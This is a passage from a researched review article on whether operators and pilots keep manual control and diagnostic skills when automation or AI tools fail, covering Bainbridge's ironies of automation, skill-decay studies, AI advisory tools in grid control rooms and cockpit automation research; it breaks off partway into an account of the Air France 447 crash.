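# Operator deskilling under AI: do manual control skills survive a failure or outage?

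## What must an operator be able to do when automation fails?

Operator deskilling is the loss of an operator's skill through disuse. An operator is the person responsible for running a process or vehicle and for stepping in when its automation fails, such as a pilot, a dispatcher balancing an electricity grid, or a member of a power station's shift crew. In most of these jobs, machines now do the routine work well, so operators get little practice at doing it themselves. Engineers and psychologists have worried about this since at least the early 1980s. Artificial intelligence gives the worry a new form because it extends automation from adjusting equipment to forecasting, spotting faults and recommending what to do, which operators used to do themselves.

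A tool outage is a period in which the automated or AI system is unavailable or the staff know it to be unusable. It differs from a blackout, which is a loss of electricity, although a mishandled tool outage on a grid could cause one. A tool outage tests whether operators can still exercise manual control, which means running the process through their own actions and judgement, without the automation or AI tool that normally does the work. This requires more than being able to work the controls.

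### Inside a control room

A control room is mostly screens, and it is often far from the equipment. In an oil refinery, operators watch temperatures, pressures and volumes, which have to stay in balance. On an electricity grid, they watch voltages, the load on each line, and the frequency of the current, which in North America has to stay close to 60 hertz. ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, is responsible for about 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

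People adjust very little of this by hand. A sensor measures the temperature in a vessel, a small computer near the equipment compares the reading with a target value, and a valve opens or closes to narrow the gap. A big plant has many such control loops. Supervisory software collects their readings, shows them on the operators' screens, and sounds an alarm when a value leaves its permitted range. On a quiet shift, an operator watches the screens, changes a target now and then, and keeps a log.

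Automation rarely covers everything. A plant may run itself in normal conditions and shut itself down, but still need people for start-up and abnormal conditions. This example comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which explains the takeover problem more clearly than most later work.

How much an operator has to do in a takeover depends on how fast the failure develops and whether the process can stop. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge advised automating it. Some failures, including some in nuclear reactors, run their course within seconds, which is too fast for a person to respond. These need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought that nobody should build the plant. Human takeover matters between these cases, when operators have minutes to act and the process has to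 keep going. Her example is an aircraft in flight. A power grid also fits, since its operators are there to prevent a shutdown.

When automation fails, an operator needs manual control skill, which is the ability to make adjustments of the right size at the right moment. The operator must also be able to work out what has gone wrong and what to do about it. Neither ability is much use without situation awareness, which means knowing the present state of the process and where it is heading. A person can have any one of these and lack the others.

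### Hand control and the step change

Bainbridge illustrated manual control with a routine task called a step change, in which an operator moves a process from one steady value to another. In earlier studies, experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible, and the process moved quickly and smoothly to its new level. When inexperienced operators did the task, the process oscillated around the target.

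In a simplified example with invented numbers, a vessel is at 80 degrees and the operator wants 90. Opening the steam valve by one point raises the temperature by two degrees, all at once, after a ten-minute delay. In a real vessel the temperature would rise gradually. An experienced operator knows both figures, so they open the valve by five points and wait ten minutes for the vessel to reach 90.

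An inexperienced operator may well make the same first move. The operator sees no change after five minutes and opens the valve by another five points. At minute ten the temperature reaches 90, which looks like success, but at minute fifteen it reaches 100. The operator closes the valve by five points, again sees no change for five minutes, and closes it by five more. At minute thirty, after four adjustments, the vessel is back at 80, where it started.

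Manual control requires knowing how far the process moves for a given adjustment, which engineers call the gain, and how long it takes to do so. Bainbridge thought these refinements of gain and timing faded most when people stopped practising. An operator who has them can make adjustments without waiting for feedback, whereas one who has lost them must wait for each reading before making the next move. That operator also cannot easily tell whether a temperature overshoot, for example, comes from a fault in the plant or from too large an adjustment. Correcting their own errors then adds to their workload. People take over when something is already wrong, so the situation probably calls for unusual actions, and for an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average.

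The studies behind this example compared experienced people with inexperienced ones. Bainbridge claims that years of watching a screen can turn an experienced operator back into an inexperienced one. That is plausible and fits what she says about physical skills in general, but studies that compare different people cannot show how far or how fast one person's skills decline without practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

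She argues more broadly that a plant designer who regards people as unreliable will try to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and those mistakes cause operating problems. Operators are also left with the tasks that the designer doesn't know how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody put together with human abilities in mind.

Once a process is automated, operators are left mostly with monitoring. Laboratory work on vigilance, going back to 1950, found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. So an alarm is needed to detect problems, and then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a vessel has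 a slow leak, the controller will open the feed valve a little further each hour, and the level will look normal until the valve can open no further.

If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, nobody monitoring it can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But the owners may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, in which case it is hard to say on what grounds the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task", and this part of her paper applies most directly to machine learning.

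The operator must then diagnose the fault. People can recall what they use often and struggle to recall what they do not. Bainbridge added that operators gain working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what follows. Classroom theory without practical exercises leaves them with facts that they do not really understand and will not remember when needed. Written procedures cannot replace this knowledge, because no set of procedures covers every fault. She found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. Calling a more senior colleague does not solve the problem either if that colleague has been out of practice for just as long.

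The first people to supervise automated plants had run those plants by hand. They could step in because they were, in her words, "riding on their skills", and she warned that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She reported this as a concern that others shared, and gave no measurements. But it would explain why an automated plant can seem safe for decades, since its early record reflects experience that operators no longer gain by working there. An operator who was thirty in 1983 would be seventy-three now, so in plants that automated early, the successors have long since taken over.

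Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, while never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. The two look the same during a tool outage, but they require different evidence. To establish deskilling, researchers must show that the same people got worse. To test for never-skilling, they must compare people who learned with the tool to people who learned without it, and those groups usually also differ in age and training.

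Operators may see the problem before their managers do. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This is a single anecdote, which she used to argue that skill matters to the people who have it. Operators who keep their skill know they can take over. Without it, the job is very boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to gain or maintain the abilities they need to handle that responsibility.

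Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. These systems rarely need a person to intervene, so their operators don't get the practice on the job that frequent alarms would give them.

Bainbridge's argument applies to control rooms with little adjustment, since Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants and took only some examples from flight decks. The weakness of relying on argument is that Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect skills to fade but says almost nothing about how much or how soon. A plant manager would need to know both to decide what to spend on training.

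### Losing track of the process

Bainbridge also saw that a takeover can go badly even when the operator's skills are intact. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to build a mental picture made up mostly of predictions and decisions about what was coming next, rather than readings. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to build this picture and so, however skilled, acts on very little information.

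In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, an older kind of AI that applies stored rules to reach a decision. When the system failed, people made decisions more slowly, and the slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing: people who had been checking a machine's answers had not thought about the task as they would have if they had worked out the answers themselves. The participants lacked an up-to-date picture of the situation. Skill lost through long disuse is a poor explanation for an effect that appeared within a laboratory experiment.

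Researchers often use the term "out of the loop" for both loss of situation awareness and loss of manual skills, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* traces one version of the term to Endsley and Kiris and lists the two losses as separate parts of it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) also separates them, and adds lapses of vigilance and excessive trust in the computer. An operator who has only lost track of the process can recover in the time it takes to read the screens and think, but extra time will not help an operator who has forgotten how to control it.

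Kaber and Endsley also divided control into four functions: monitoring the process, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They built ten levels of automation by giving each function to the person, the computer, or both. They tested these levels on thirty university students, who had to eliminate boxes moving across a display before they reached the centre. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, control reverted to the student three times without warning, for a minute each time. In the other two, the display froze at random moments and the students answered questions about what was happening.

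The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer carried out actions they had chosen, and with fewer when they and the computer drew up the strategy jointly. They overlooked the most boxes when working entirely by hand. The task was a game with coloured boxes, so the numbers should not be applied to a refinery, but the results show that automation can help during normal operation. That benefit is why owners install such systems despite the takeover problem. It is less clear whether keeping the operator partly involved preserves the ability to take over. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes only a few systematic studies of this, with mixed results.

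Automation bias is another kind of failure, in which an operator follows a tool's wrong advice or misses what the tool fails to flag. Kaber and Endsley recount a crash at Detroit in 1987, when a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The automatic system that should have warned the crew did not work that day, and the crew relied on it instead of checking for themselves. All but one of those on board died. The pilots did not know that they needed to set the flaps, and nothing in this account suggests that they had forgotten how.

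Deskilling shows up when people know the tool isn't working, unlike automation bias, which causes errors while they believe it is. The Detroit crew never had a tool outage in the sense used here, because nobody had told them that the warning system wasn't working. An operator with excellent manual skills can still accept bad advice, and one who is badly out of practice can do fine for years as long as the advice is good. The two problems are probably related, though, because someone who can no longer work out the answer will find it harder to notice when the tool gets it wrong.

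### Which AI tools are in control rooms

Most of the automation that Bainbridge described adjusts equipment, whereas most of the AI that utilities have added to it only advises. These AI advisory tools flag, predict or recommend, and a person still decides what to do.

ERCOT's August 2025 review lists two machine-learning tools in current use. One forecasts the charge held in grid batteries and the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. The other detects anomalies in market prices. ERCOT describes software that would recommend actions to grid operators in real time as something that could help in future. It also judged that the large language models of 2025, the technology behind chatbots, were not reliable enough for critical applications, though they might support experts.

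The fullest recent list of AI tools for the grid comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) covers transmission and distribution, meaning the wires rather than the power stations. It sorts the tools into those for fault detection, prediction, control or optimisation, and business support. One example is Genie, an assistant on trial at the California grid operator, CAISO. Operators there have to read many reports about out-of-service equipment, often under time pressure, and work out what each means for the grid. Genie extracts the relevant details, matches them with weather and system data, and summarises them for the operator in plain language.

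Southern California Edison's chatbot, Orca, is further removed from grid operation. It uses the company's manuals and data to answer questions from engineers in the centre that looks after the telecommunications network, who do not dispatch power.

Tools that act on their own are rarer. The clearest example Stewart and colleagues give is an AI system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing. By automatically rerouting power and isolating faults, it has reportedly prevented 536 local blackouts and more than 48,000 minutes without supply. The system also sends out repair crews, and the published figures do not separate what the software switched by itself from what people did on its advice. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous control.

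Some modern local controllers also run small, pre-trained AI models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a process in a safe state, according to guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, and seven partner agencies. Predictive models like these are typical of a plant's operational layers, while language models are mostly used on the business side. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such plants, and list the erosion of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI.

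The table shows what each tool does and what people would have to do during an outage. The last column is inferred from each tool's function.

| Tool | Advises or acts | Work that returns to people | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and large-load forecasting, Texas | Advises | Estimating supply and demand from simpler forecasts and experience | ERCOT |
| Genie, California (pilot) | Advises | Reading equipment reports and judging their effect on the grid | Stewart and colleagues |
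| Orca, Southern California Edison | Advises | Searching manuals and diagnosing telecom faults | Stewart and colleagues |
| Transformer prediction and rerouting, Louisiana | Both | Locating faults and deciding how to switch circuits | Stewart and colleagues |
| Models inside local controllers | Acts | Noticing a drift and bringing equipment to a safe state | CISA and ASD's ACSC |

These descriptions date from 2025, and the list has probably grown since. Stewart and colleagues report that vendors are racing to add AI to their products, and that small utilities, which tend to buy ready-made software, are adopting it despite seeing risks.

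If Genie fails, little of the work that returns to operators is manual control. They have to read a stack of reports quickly and understand what the reports mean together, which takes diagnosis and situation awareness, but they don't have to steady an oscillating process. Research on pilots' manual flying or on step changes is therefore more relevant to losing the older layer of automation, the controllers that open and close valves, than to losing the AI on top of it. A closer comparison for losing the AI is with other people who take advice from software, such as doctors reading scans.

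Bainbridge wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who works out the sequence of actions alone, and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". Stewart and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the grid, that reliance on AI could condition people not to understand the system on which the AI itself depends. Neither quantified the effect. If they are right, a tool that only advises could still erode skill, because operators who make every decision themselves may, over the years, do less and less of the thinking behind those decisions.

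## How quickly do unpractised skills fade, and which go first?

Bainbridge gave reasons to expect that operators lose skills they do not use, but did not estimate how quickly. Psychologists have studied skill retention since the early 1900s, later often for armed forces and space agencies, which train people for tasks they may perform once or never. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, reviews several dozen of these experiments, which measure skill decay, the fall in performance after a period without practice. The results generally support Bainbridge, but the loss varies too much between tasks for a single rate to describe it.

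### How researchers measure skill decay

Researchers usually measure skill loss by training a group to a set standard, such as one run without errors, and testing them straight away. After days, weeks or months without practice, the group takes the same test again, and the researchers compare the scores. Because the same people take both tests, the comparison can show deskilling.

One study may count errors while another records seconds. To combine them, researchers convert each result into an effect size, d:

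d = (average score after the break − average score just after training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trainees average 80 points just after training, with a standard deviation of 10, and 70 points eight months later. The drop is one standard deviation, so d is −1. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee now performs like someone who would have ranked 16th from the bottom in a group of 100 just after training.

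The value of d alone cannot show whether people can still do the job, even when the decline sounds serious. If the standard deviation had been 2 points, a fall from 80 to 78 would also have given a d of −1, and a shift supervisor might not have noticed the difference.

### Skill loss by length of break

The standard reference is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis that combined 178 results from about fifty articles. The last column of the table converts each effect size into a rank, again assuming a bell curve.

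| Time without practice | Results | Effect size (d) | Matching rank from the bottom, out of 100, just after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | 0.02 | 51 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 16 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 6 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 18 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 26 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 8 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 15 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 | 10 |

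The average across all the results was −0.95, a large loss by the usual conventions. Longer breaks went with larger losses overall, but the loss was smaller by the third month than at two weeks. This doesn't mean that people recovered part of a skill, because each row pools different tasks and people. For the same reason, the table cannot serve as a forgetting curve for any one skill.

Arthur and colleagues give the loss after more than a year as d = −1.4 in their abstract but −1.27 in their table. They also wrote that after a year the average participant performed at less than 92% of the earlier level. That would be a modest loss, but the 92% is almost certainly a percentile, because with a d of −1.4, about 92% of people just after training would outscore the average person after the break.

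A plant manager would probably care most about the bottom rows, which have the least data. More than half of the 178 results come from breaks of a week or less, and only 14 from breaks of over six months. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer meta-analysis with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, criticises the earlier reviews for drawing on a modest number of studies, most of them with short breaks.

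### Which skills go first

Arthur and colleagues found that skill at cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, faded more than skill at physical ones, with effect sizes of −1.15 and −0.75. Studies of airline pilots also suggest that thinking skills fade before manual skills. If this holds in control rooms, operators would lose the ability to diagnose a fault before they lost the ability to steady a valve.

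The gap was wider between tasks scored for accuracy (−1.00) and tasks scored for speed (−0.32). Part of this gap may reflect the difference between physical and other tasks, since more than half of the speed results came from physical tasks but only about a third of the accuracy results did. Arthur and colleagues had too few studies to separate the two effects.

Overlearning, which means continuing to practise after reaching the standard, made little difference to skill decay in the meta-analysis. A trainee who needs ten attempts to get through a procedure without errors and then does five more has done 50% overlearning. The effect was smaller than expected, and earlier reviewers had ranked overlearning among the strongest protections against decay. However, only 30 of the 178 results included information on overlearning, and the amounts of extra practice were similar, so this is weak evidence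 that extra practice is useless.

The evidence on step-by-step procedures conflicts. Gawron describes a 1972 experiment on simulated space flight in which continuous control declined only moderately in the first three months, while procedures had declined sharply after one month. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, with fixed sequences such as preflight checks declining less (−0.71) than open-ended tasks (−1.04). But their open-ended group combined problem solving with steering and consisted mostly of cognitive tasks, which could explain the result.

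Not all procedures fade quickly. In a 1978 experiment described in Gawron's review, people learned to run a conveyor painting process with 83 steps and 24 numerical settings, and showed no significant loss after 70 days. A 1976 review concluded that people retain procedures and continuous control about equally well when the tasks are equally well organised. A start-up sequence in which each step follows from the last may therefore be easier to retain than a list of unrelated settings.

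### Hand control after six months

Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, followed one manual control skill for six months at Delft University of Technology, in work shared with NASA's Ames Research Center. The 38 participants, nearly all students and all new to the task, used a sidestick to make a simulated airliner follow a constantly changing target in pitch (nose up or down) and roll (wings tilting). Each person did 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. One group then returned after six months, a second after three and six months, and a third after two, four and six months.

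People retained most of the skill. Training had cut the average pitch error from 3.5–5.8 degrees to about 1.3, and at each group's first return it was 0.19 degrees higher. People had learned to control roll more slowly. Roll error fell from 5.6–7.1 degrees to about 1.8 during training, and was 0.58 degrees higher at the first return.

Wijlens and colleagues found that people who returned after two months had lost about as much skill as those who returned after six, which suggests an early drop followed by a plateau. They had predicted that the skill would hold at first and then decline sharply. The finding is tentative because each group had only 12 or 13 people. At six months, the group that had practised once in between did worse than the group that had not practised at all. The difference was not statistically significant, but it illustrates how noisy results from such small groups are.

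This is mildly encouraging for control rooms. But the task gave instant feedback, so it hardly tested the memory of gain and timing that an operator needs in a slow process.

### Fault handling after eight months

*Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which is closer to control-room work. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits, and a change in one of these affects the others, as in a process plant. The operator watches, takes manual control when something fails, and diagnoses the fault. Twenty-five people from the University of Hull, mostly engineers and scientists, trained for about six hours. Roughly half learned to follow set procedures, and the rest learned how the system worked. Seventeen came back eight months later and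 repeated the one-hour test.

They had improved on the main measure, with readings outside their limits 5.2% of the time in the first test and 3.0% in the second. The gain came mostly from the hardest faults, in which the relevant control panel had also failed. For the faults people had practised in training, the figure rose, but only from 0.4% to 0.9%.

Fault diagnosis slowed from 101 seconds to 122. Nearly all of the delay came from people who had learned procedures. They slowed from 92 seconds to 131, while those who had learned how the system worked slowed from 109 to 113. The share of faults that people got wrong at the first attempt rose from 13% to 18%, but this change was not statistically significant.

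Sauer and colleagues' study could have missed harm from eight months away. After the first test, they questioned everyone about the hardest faults, which may have set people thinking about solutions. The second test began with a three-minute warm-up, and participants had a fault-finding guide beside them throughout. Sauer and colleagues estimated the statistical power of their analyses at 0.12 to 0.52, so even the most powerful analysis had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect.

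The guide may also explain why people became slower but not clearly less accurate. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the procedure group made up for what it had forgotten by spending longer looking things up. Most control rooms also have written procedures, so forgetting there might first show up as slower responses. The delay would do little harm in a slow failure but could be serious in a fast one.

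*Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), tested five military air traffic controllers, one of them still in training, before and after two to four months without simulator practice. Each controller handled busy traffic in a simulator. Then the instrument landing system, which normally guides aircraft to the runway, failed, and the controller had to guide a pilot down using radar and radio, which controllers rarely do.

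Ten Hove and colleagues tested five people before and after a break from practice. Instructors gave an average score of 7.0 out of 10 both times. The score for busy traffic fell from 6.8 to 6.2, and the score for the radar approach rose from 7.4 to 7.6. The researchers ran no statistical tests because the group was so small. Two of the five also kept working operational shifts between the tests, so their break from practice was far from complete.

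Time away alone does not easily explain the individual results. One instructor, whom the study classed as a novice, scored 7 for handling busy traffic after eighteen months without doing so. After three practice sessions and a break of three and a half months, the instructor scored 5. Poor sleep the night before the second test may have mattered more than the break. In that test the instructor gave 31 radio instructions to bring the aircraft down, against an average of 16, but still got a passing score for the approach, so the score alone did not show how much harder the work had become.

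Ten Hove and colleagues concluded that controllers above novice level should show no skill decay for at least four months. A sample of five people is too small to support that conclusion, especially as no experienced controllers in operational service were available to take part.

### Relearning

Someone who performs poorly on the first attempt after a long break may still have the skill. Bjork and Bjork (2024), in *Science Behind Learning*, distinguish storage strength, how firmly something is established in memory, from retrieval strength, how easily a person can access it now. On their account, disuse weakens retrieval strength but leaves storage strength intact. For example, someone who cannot recall an old telephone number will usually relearn it faster than they would learn a new one.

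This theory, from 1992, revises one from 1914 in which memories decayed simply because time passed. According to Psychology in Action, a website about psychological research, later researchers attributed forgetting to interference from other things a person has learned.

If the skill is still stored, relearning should be quicker than learning, and the Delft experiment allows a comparison. Wijlens and colleagues fitted their results to a curve in which every run closes the same fraction, F, of the gap between a person's current error and the lowest error they are heading for:

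error after i runs = lowest error + (1 − F)^i × (starting error − lowest error)

In the group that went six months without practice, F for pitch was 0.065 during training, a rate that halves the gap in about ten runs. On return it was 0.226, which halves the gap in fewer than three. The improvement in roll was smaller, from about fifteen runs to ten. The gap was much narrower on return, which makes these estimates less certain.

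A 1972 review, which Gawron summarises, found that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the trials they had first needed. In a 1971 study of instrument flying, commercial pilots whose skills had slipped needed 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air to become proficient again. Private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

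A training department can accommodate these relearning times, but they are far too long for a sudden failure. An operator with ten minutes to stabilise a process can use only the skill they can recall at once, which the Bjorks call retrieval strength. In the Delft simulator, people could make mistakes safely and saw their score after each run. Even so, five runs, or seven and a half minutes of practice, brought them back to their old level after two months away but not after three months. During a tool outage, an operator would be relearning on the live process, where even the first mistakes have real consequences.

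Quick relearning helps more when operators have warning, as when a company takes a tool out of service for maintenance, or when an outage lasts for days. Operators might then struggle for the first few hours and manage reasonably well after that. A test of readiness for a sudden failure should therefore measure their first attempt without a warm-up, while a test for a long outage should measure how soon they recover their skills.

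Bjork and Bjork also warn that people can improve greatly during a training session without learning much that lasts. A company that certifies operators on the last day of a course tests them when what they learned is easiest to recall.

### Experts who watch but do not control

Most of this evidence comes from beginners. Arthur and colleagues note that 88% of their results came from laboratory studies, in which participants typically learn an unfamiliar task in a few hours or days. Wijlens and colleagues used novices because they could not ask pilots to stop flying for six months.

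An experienced operator's years of practice should slow the loss of skill, but the operator may also have gone years without manual control, which should deepen it. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger. One of the few studies of skilled people over long breaks, from 1973, tested 15 naval aviators on simulated carrier landings. According to Gawron, those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those still flying, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group. This fits a plateau, but the study compared different people at each stage, and the groups were tiny.

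People in retention studies also leave the task altogether, whereas an operator sits in front of the process every day. More participants or longer breaks would not remove this difference. Watching may help, since someone who follows the readings and thinks about what they would do is rehearsing. Arthur and colleagues counted mental rehearsal as practice and left out studies that included it. But watching could also do harm, if years of leaving the controller alone build habits that interfere with taking over. Finding out would require a group that kept watching the process throughout the break without touching the controls, and neither the Delft nor the Hull experiment had one.

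## Has cockpit automation weakened manual flying?

Airline pilots spend hundreds of hours a year in the cockpit while automation does most of the flying, although they usually still handle the take-off and landing themselves. Aviation has the longest record of skilled people supervising reliable automation, and it has realistic simulators in which researchers can turn the automation off.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

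*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) studied sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 623 of them in the past year. All said they had practised flying by hand on basic instruments a great deal when they first trained.

An airliner has several automated systems, and the researchers removed them separately. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates the control movements needed and displays them as crossbars for the pilot to follow. The flight management computer handles navigation. Pilots enter the route before departure, and the computer then tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg automatically. A crew alerting system detects failures and alerts the pilots.

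The researchers tested hand-eye skills by having the pilots fly an arrival, an approach, and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. The navigation test covered the same stages of flight without the flight management computer, so pilots had to navigate with a chart and radio beacons. The researchers counted only large errors, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

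| Task | Automation removed | Attempts with a large error |
|---|---|---|
| Holding course on arrival | Autopilot and flight director | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Holding altitude on arrival | Autopilot and flight director | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Holding speed on arrival | Autopilot and flight director | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Tuning a radio beacon | Flight management computer | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Staying above the minimum altitude on approach | Flight management computer | 3 of 16 (19%) |
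| Setting the final approach course | Flight management computer | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Flying the right heading on the missed approach | Flight management computer | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Finding the point at which to break off the landing | Flight management computer | 7 of 16 (44%) |

With all the automation on, the pilots had missed one altitude and four speeds out of 48 on the arrival. They were somewhat less precise when flying by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant. They missed more speeds (11 of 48) when they flew by hand with the flight director and autothrottle still on than when they flew without the flight director. Casner and colleagues suspected that the cause was the autothrottle, or the pilots' understanding of how it behaves without the autopilot. Hand flying was weakest in the missed approach, where pilots missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds.

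Navigation went much worse, and only one pilot made none of these errors. The pilots still knew how to work the old equipment, since fifteen of the sixteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen reached it. But four pilots read a descent on the chart, said it aloud, and then did not fly it because they had lost their place in the flight. Casner told Inside Science, a science news service, that building and updating a picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

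The earlier distinction between losing track of a process and losing a skill is harder to apply here. These pilots lost track even while navigating for themselves, probably because their skill at keeping track had weakened.

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers secretly disabled the alerting system and made instruments fail. All sixteen pilots remarked that something was wrong when the altimeter lagged. Five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the eleven who checked. The researchers then made every airspeed reading false. Fifteen pilots slowed so much that the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the others had four to thirteen. Pilots who sometimes practised puzzling failures in their airline's refresher training did no better, possibly because airlines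 rehearse only a few familiar failures.

### Why hand-eye skills held up better

Casner and colleagues think the pilots had once practised hand flying until it needed no thought, and that skills learned this well resist forgetting. They cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills largely survived the break, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills declined significantly.

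Eleven of the sixteen 747 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay sharp, although only two also turned off the flight director. None practised navigating by beacon. The results could therefore reflect how much the pilots still practised each skill, as well as how durable it was. Pilots who practised flying by hand more often did not do significantly better on the arrival or approach, but with only sixteen pilots, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

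About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the automation on, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). These correlations correspond to about 31% of the variation between pilots in navigation errors and 58% in stall warnings.

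Casner and colleagues suggest that watching a process can maintain a skill, provided the pilot follows what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but they measured attention and errors in the same session, and a pilot who was distracted that day might have done badly however well they normally monitor.

The experiment also tested each pilot only once, so it could not measure how much their skills had declined. Their unaided performance was poor in places, and their training makes it likely that they had once been better. Casner and colleagues add that their reassuring result on hand flying may not apply to future pilots who get less hand flying in their initial training.

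### Recent practice and total experience

An error threshold of 300 feet is too coarse to detect a slight decline in a pilot's manual flying skill. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) used a finer measure, how far an aircraft drifted from the radio beams that lead to the runway. In a simulator, 126 randomly selected pilots flew the approach by hand without a flight director. They were grouped by rank (captain or first officer) and fleet (short-haul or long-haul).

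Whether pilots flew short-haul or long-haul best predicted their accuracy, and the long-haul pilots did worse. They made two or three landings a month, compared with 16 or 17 for short-haul pilots. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type, or time since flight school. Employers who assume that an operator can take over because of 25 years of experience are therefore relying on one of the weaker predictors.

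Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) similarly found that airline pilots' control technique in a simulator was related to very recent flying experience. They analysed how the pilots moved the controls as well as the path the aircraft followed. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' deficiencies in that study as rustiness, with few errors large enough to matter in operation.

These correlations have several possible explanations. Long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in age, fatigue, or the aircraft they fly, and random selection within each fleet does not remove differences between the fleets. Total experience had only a weak influence, which makes seniority a less likely explanation but does not rule out the others. Even if practice is the cause, Haslbeck and Hörmann's subtitle, which says that automation erodes these skills, goes further than the comparison supports. Both fleets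 used automation, but their pilots differed greatly in how often they landed, and long-haul pilots would make few landings even without an autopilot.

A stronger test would randomly assign some pilots to fly by hand more often, then compare everyone's scores before and after. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul work, which would offer a chance to run a similar test. Gan and Gan (2026) review the aviation studies in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* and conclude that none of the evidence isolates the link between a change in practice and later unaided performance.

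How rusty pilots appear depends on the test. In 2010 the Flight Safety Foundation published a study of thirty American airline pilots who flew basic manoeuvres without autothrottle, flight director, map or briefing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, required a score of 4 on a five-point scale. The pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US transport department's inspector general. Yet 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

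Some of the thirty pilots may never have reached a 4 with so much automation switched off, so those scores don't prove deskilling. All of them had passed official checks, but a pilot can pass a check with some of the automation on. One pilot who conducts checks for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can".

### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board and later crashed into the Atlantic. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, published its final report in 2012, after search teams had recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

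Soon after two in the morning the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge at 35,000 feet. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected after the computers received conflicting readings from the airspeed probes, which ice crystals had probably blocked. The computers also withdrew the protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

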